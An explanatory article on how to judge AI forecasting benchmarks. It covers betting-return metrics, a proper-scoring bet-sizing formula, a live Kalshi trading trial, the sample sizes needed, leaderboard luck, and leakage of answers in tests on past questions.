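Prophet Arena also compares models with the market by calculating whether bets based on their forecasts would have made money. A hypothetical bettor spends $1 on every market, buying Yes if the model's probability is above the price and No if it is below. The model's average return is the average payout per $1 bet, so 1 is break-even.

Betting returns can rank forecasters very differently from the Brier score. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 0.6 and a price of 50 cents. Model A forecasts 0.45 and model B forecasts 0.9. A is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against B's 0.33. But A's forecast is below the price while the true probability is above it, so A buys No and gets back 80 cents per dollar on average. B buys Yes and gets back $1.20. B would have made the same bet with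 a forecast of 0.51, because the bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price.

All 23 models lost money. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, returning 98 cents per dollar, while GPT-5, the most accurate, returned 94 cents. The margins of error are wide enough that a few models' true returns may have been about break-even. Still, these results do not seem to justify the preprint's abstract listing "promising market returns" among the models' strengths.

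The paper may mean that the returns are good compared with the market baseline, which got back only 90 cents. It states that leading proprietary models consistently beat the baseline on this measure, but only two of the four in its main table did.

The baseline's return means very little. Its forecast always equals the price, so a trader who believed it would have no reason to buy either Yes or No, and the return depends on how the betting rule breaks the tie. The rule in the main text buys Yes, which amounts to betting on every outcome of every event, while the rule in an appendix buys No, which amounts to betting against all of them.

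The 10% loss suggests that Kalshi's prices were biased, because a blanket bet at fair prices would break even on average if Yes and No together cost exactly $1, as the appendix assumes. Whichever side the baseline bought was probably overpriced. Cheap contracts could explain much of the loss, because the baseline bets as much on a 1-cent long shot as on a favourite.

### A better way to size bets

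GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market and still lost money. One likely reason is that flat $1 bets treat a disagreement of one percentage point the same as a disagreement of 40. Gu and colleagues propose bets that grow with the disagreement. For a yes-or-no market scored with the Brier score, if the forecast is p and the price is q, the forecaster buys 2(p − q) Yes contracts, or No contracts if the number is negative. The profit is then:

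profit = (market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score) + (p − q)² − cost of moving the price

This holds whatever the outcome, so it can be averaged over any series of bets. A forecaster with a better average Brier score than the market is certain to profit over that series, provided the cost of moving the price does not exceed the (p − q)² terms. Gu and colleagues prove a similar result for every strictly proper scoring rule, each with its own betting formula. They also prove that no essentially different strategy guarantees a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster is more accurate than the market.

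The formula matters most when an event has several outcomes. In one of their examples, three contracts cost 10, 89 and 1 cents, a forecaster gives probabilities of 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecast is very inaccurate, but less so than the market prices. A bettor who acts only on the largest disagreement buys the first contract for 10 cents when it is worth 5. The formula also bets heavily against the second contract, which costs 89 cents and is worth 10, so its expected profit is about 72 cents.

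Because of the (p − q)² term, a forecaster can profit without being more accurate than the market. The independent model that forecast 0.60 when the price was 70 cents and the true probability was 0.65 only tied the market on the Brier score. Under this formula, it would stake 6 cents on No and make 1 cent on average, while the copier would never bet. Profit can therefore reflect useful independent information that the Brier score does not capture.

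The guarantee covers only whether there is a profit, so the profit could be tiny and the strategy very risky. The forecaster also has to beat the price they actually pay, which includes the gap between buying and selling prices. It is easy to use the wrong price, as the paper did with the Cousins contract. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3% chance that Cousins would stay or retire, and the paper sized the bet by the 75-point gap between that forecast and the 78-cent Yes price. But the bet was on No, which cost 83 cents and so implied a 17% chance of Yes. By the paper's own rule for such cases, the relevant gap was 14 points.

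Gu and colleagues tested the strategy in simulated trades on past Kalshi markets, assuming that bets don't move the price. On 200 shared events, it returned 22% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Gemini 3, the two models in the main comparison that beat the market's Brier score. In the abstract, they call it the only strategy that reliably turns accuracy into profit, but equal-sized bets on every market also made money for both models, returning 5% and 1%.

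Newer models have done better. In a larger dataset, five of 18 model entries beat the market's Brier score by 0.003 to 0.008, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. Two of the five were versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the others were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Their simulated returns were between 26% and 39%, although real trading would have reduced them. This is much stronger evidence that models can beat Kalshi's prices than the 2025 results were.

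### Trading with real money

The paper also reports a live trial on Kalshi. One of its five authors, Nicole Kagan, works at Kalshi Research, and the other four are at the University of Chicago and New York University Shanghai. Kalshi charges fees on trades, so it benefits if people believe good forecasting is profitable.

The researchers gave $200 to an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro. The agent did its own Google searches and reconsidered its positions every two hours. It traded in markets that closed within 2 to 14 days and stopped trading three hours before an event resolved. The researchers excluded some kinds of market in advance, such as those on whether a public figure would mention a particular topic, because models had done badly on them in earlier data. Over 26 trading days in April and May 2026, the agent traded in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a return of 80%.

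One of the trades in the paper shows how such an agent can find an edge. The contract was on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, so traders expected a lower figure, and the agent initially bet the same way. It then worked out that the official report gave stocks as of 7 a.m. on a Friday, before the first shipments could count. It bought 81 Yes contracts at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87 cents. After subtracting its earlier losses on the same market, it made $45.65. But the paper dates this trade to late March, before the stated trial period, so it may have come from a different run.

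An 80% return in under a month could easily be luck. The paper reports a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 3.35, but that figure is scaled up to a full year. Over the actual period, the average daily return was only about 0.9 standard errors above zero.

The profit formula also suggests that the agent was lucky. Gu and colleagues attribute 72 percentage points of the return to accuracy and 8 to disagreement with the price. If the agent's probabilities had been exactly right, the market's extra Brier error would have averaged (p − q)², and the two parts would have been about equal. The agent's own forecasts therefore implied an expected return of roughly 17%. Good luck probably explains most of the gap between that and the actual return, though the forecasts may also have been too cautious.

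In less than a month, the agent in the trial paid $26.31 in fees, or 13% of its $200 starting budget. Only 236 of its 396 orders were filled, because there often weren't enough contracts on sale at the price it wanted. Anyone betting much more would also push prices against themselves.

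## How many events, and of what kind, a forecasting claim needs

Prophet Arena's 2025 results cover 72,136 markets, but these belong to only 1,367 events, about 53 markets each. The number of events is a much better guide to the size of the sample, because forecasts within an event tend to be right or wrong together. If the Boston Celtics win the NBA championship, the markets on every other team resolve to no, and a forecaster who rated the Celtics too low probably rated some rivals too high. Markets on whether Bitcoin will finish the year above $200,000 and above $220,000 are linked even more closely, since the same price settles both. Prophet Arena's Brier score weights events equally, but its calibration error pools all the markets.

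### How many events a small gap needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same events, and the difference between their Brier scores varies from event to event with a standard deviation of s. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of g at the usual 5% significance level, the number of events has to be about:

n = 7.85 × (s / g)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. Halving the gap quadruples the number of events needed.

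If s is 0.1, reliably detecting a gap of 0.003, GPT-5's lead over the market, takes about 8,700 events, more than six times as many as Prophet Arena had. Detecting a gap of 0.017, the superforecasters' lead over the best model on ForecastBench in January 2026, takes only about 270. With 1,367 events, the smallest gap a test could reliably detect is about 0.008.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 0.1, which can be checked with a formula from *Foresight Arena*. This benchmark tests models on live Polymarket questions and records their forecasts on a public blockchain so that nobody can alter them later. The paper shows that if an event has true probability q and market price b, and the model forecasts p, the score difference has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². For a toss-up (q = 0.5), the standard deviation equals the gap between the forecast and the price, so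 0.1 corresponds to a model that typically differs from the market by 10 percentage points.

*Foresight Arena*'s own calculation assumes toss-ups, a 15-point disagreement and a one-sided test, which is slightly easier to pass. With about seven markets per round, it gives:

| True lead over the market | Predictions needed | Rounds needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
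| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

The benchmark had run 50 rounds by April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these leads was statistically significant. The standard errors imply that s was about 0.07 for these models, so the planning figures were probably too pessimistic. But even at that value, detecting a gap of 0.003 would still take about 4,300 events.

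### Why overlapping margins don't settle it

GPT-5's score of 0.184 and the market's 0.187 each have a margin of error of 0.006, so their intervals mostly overlap. The overlap doesn't show that the gap is due to chance, because much of each margin comes from which events happened to be in the sample, and both forecasters faced the same events. A run of upsets that added 0.005 to both scores, for example, would leave the gap unchanged.

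Comparing two forecasters requires the margin of error on the difference between their scores, which shrinks as the scores become more correlated. Yang and colleagues ignore this correlation because they calculate each forecaster's margin separately, by repeatedly resampling that forecaster's own scores. Their margins imply that a forecaster's score varies between events with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If GPT-5's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the market's, the standard deviation of the difference, s, is about 0.1 and the gap is 0.003 ± 0.005. If the correlation is 0.9, the gap is 0.003 ± 0.0027, which just excludes zero.

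A high correlation is plausible because the models see the market price and mostly follow it. So GPT-5 may really have been slightly more accurate than the market on this kind of event. The researchers could check this by resampling the differences in the data they already have.

### A benchmark made mostly of sport

Sport made up 76% of the events, entertainment 8%, politics 7% and everything else 9%. The political events number about 96, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.03 if s is 0.1, but most of the gaps between leading models are much smaller. Political events are also more likely than sports events to be linked, since one election can affect dozens of them.

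Yang and colleagues respond to the imbalance by rescoring the models on sets with less sport. They start from 816 events, using only forecasts made by 10 September 2025, and draw two smaller sets from them:

| Forecaster | Original mix (816 events) | Half sport (250 events) | Quarter sport (152 events) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
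| Market baseline | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.195 | 0.165 | 0.157 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.230 | 0.202 | 0.210 |

The five models stay in the same order, and the researchers conclude that their results are robust to the mix of events. The stable order is reasonable evidence that GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Scout doesn't depend on sports events. It is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because the smaller sets reuse events from the larger one and the smallest has only about 38 political events.

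The comparison with the market does depend on the mix of events. The market's fall from third to fourth means little, because it trails Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.001 or 0.002. GPT-5's lead over the market matters more, growing from 0.009 to 0.018 and then 0.021. If s is 0.1, the margin of error on the last figure is about 0.016, so the lead is probably not just luck. Models may do better relative to traders outside sport, where there is no live score for prices to follow.

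GPT-5 led the market by 0.009 on the 816 events but by only 0.003 on all 1,367. If the full set is the 816 plus later events, the market must have beaten GPT-5 by about 0.006 on the later ones. Such a reversal within weeks would be a good reason to want results from several separate periods.

ForecastBench has a different imbalance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a breakdown of 6,402 of its questions. About half came from a single database of armed conflict and protest, and all of those followed one of two templates. The question about riots in the Philippines came from one of these templates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues think answering such questions is closer to predicting time series than to exercising general judgement.

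The mix of questions also affects which skills the Brier score rewards. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are toss-ups and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves their score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall. A benchmark with this mix would rank the second forecaster higher, although someone worried about disasters would much prefer the first.

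### Few human forecasts, many AI entrants

Comparisons with skilled people have much smaller samples. Each Metaculus season has about 100 questions that both Pros and bots answer. In spring 2026, the margin of error on the gap between the teams was 3.6 points, so a season like that can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. That is enough to detect the Pros' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025, but not their 1.25-point lead in spring 2026. If the true gap were 1.25 points, detecting it would take about 1,700 questions, or 17 seasons, and both teams would change substantially in that time.

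Splitting a season by question type leaves even fewer questions in each group. The bots scored −2.5 against the Pros on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric ones. Metaculus advises readers not to put much trust in these differences.

ForecastBench has thousands of questions, but its superforecasters answered few of them. According to Dominus, their score is based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. The two sets count equally, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question. Any claim that an AI has passed the superforecasters on market questions is based on those 57 questions.

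Testing many AI entrants also creates a problem, because more of them will do well by luck. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price, and two looked significantly better. Luck alone would produce about that many, because about 90 of the entries could plausibly have been exactly as accurate as the market, and an entry that accurate has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better.

Early leads on such leaderboards often disappear. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but three had slipped below it by April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment called this "noise in a small sample". The Forecasting Research Institute keeps new systems off the main leaderboard for 50 days, which helps. But according to Dominus's summary of the institute's analysis, only about 70% of the systems in the top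 quarter on market questions kept their place even after that wait.

*Foresight Arena* is open to the same objection when it names the best model in each subject. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 led on cryptocurrency and politics and GPT-5.2 on sport, and takes this as a sign of real specialisation. But each subject had at most 84 markets, and one of the five models would have come first in each even if all were equally good.

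A forecaster who cares only about finishing first can benefit from gambling. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether a long series of later tosses will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster, who doesn't know which, says 50% every time and has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always says two-thirds scores 0.22 if the guess is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. The gambler's average score is worse, at 0.28, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a second gambler always says one-third, the honest forecaster will almost never finish first.

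A single presidential election could affect the outcomes of many political and economic questions at once. The winner of one forecasting contest for 2022 admitted to choosing answers that maximised the chance of winning. It is unclear whether language models do anything like this, but even without such a strategy, if many overconfident systems enter, the ones whose guesses come true will rank at the top. Scoring the same systems over several separate periods would expose most of these lucky winners.

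### What live questions fix

Many studies avoid waiting for results by testing models on events that have already happened, usually ones from after the model's training data ends. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak into these tests.

Including a question in a test can reveal its answer. In 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 was a fair question. A test conducted in 2025 could include it only if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in the 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% of those in a later dataset.

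Search engines also leak later information, even when researchers restrict the dates. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with the pandemic. The pages may have been that old, but the engine ranked them using what people cared about later.

A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o normally denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting.

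Questions that software writes from old news articles can also give away their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one set of these questions, without giving it any news, and it got up to 80% of the four-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

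They show that leaks could have inflated published results, but they have no proof that any leak did. Live benchmarks such as Prophet Arena, ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments prevent all of these leaks. Linked outcomes, unbalanced question mixes and models that win by luck remain problems, and models can still copy a market price.

Live testing is also biased towards questions that resolve quickly. A market on whether an event will happen by 2030 can resolve in 2026 only if the event happens or becomes impossible. Early results therefore provide little evidence about long-range forecasting, and they can make forecasters who lean towards yes look better than they are.

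Metaculus distrusts claims that AI systems match superforecasters when the evidence comes from past questions, partly because later information can leak into the tests and partly because the samples are small. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system and 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 past questions. The system was ahead only after a statistical correction that the researchers didn't apply to the crowd. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999. Its searches may also have returned articles from after the forecast date, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

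Metaculus considers the AIA Forecaster's claim the best supported of these. That system scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecaster median on two past rounds of ForecastBench, and its developers estimated that 1.65% of its search results contained leaks. That 0.003 gap is as small as GPT-5's lead over Kalshi. The developers also tested the system live against market prices on 64 markets, but said that was too few to tell which was more accurate. If s is 0.1, a test of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.035 or more.
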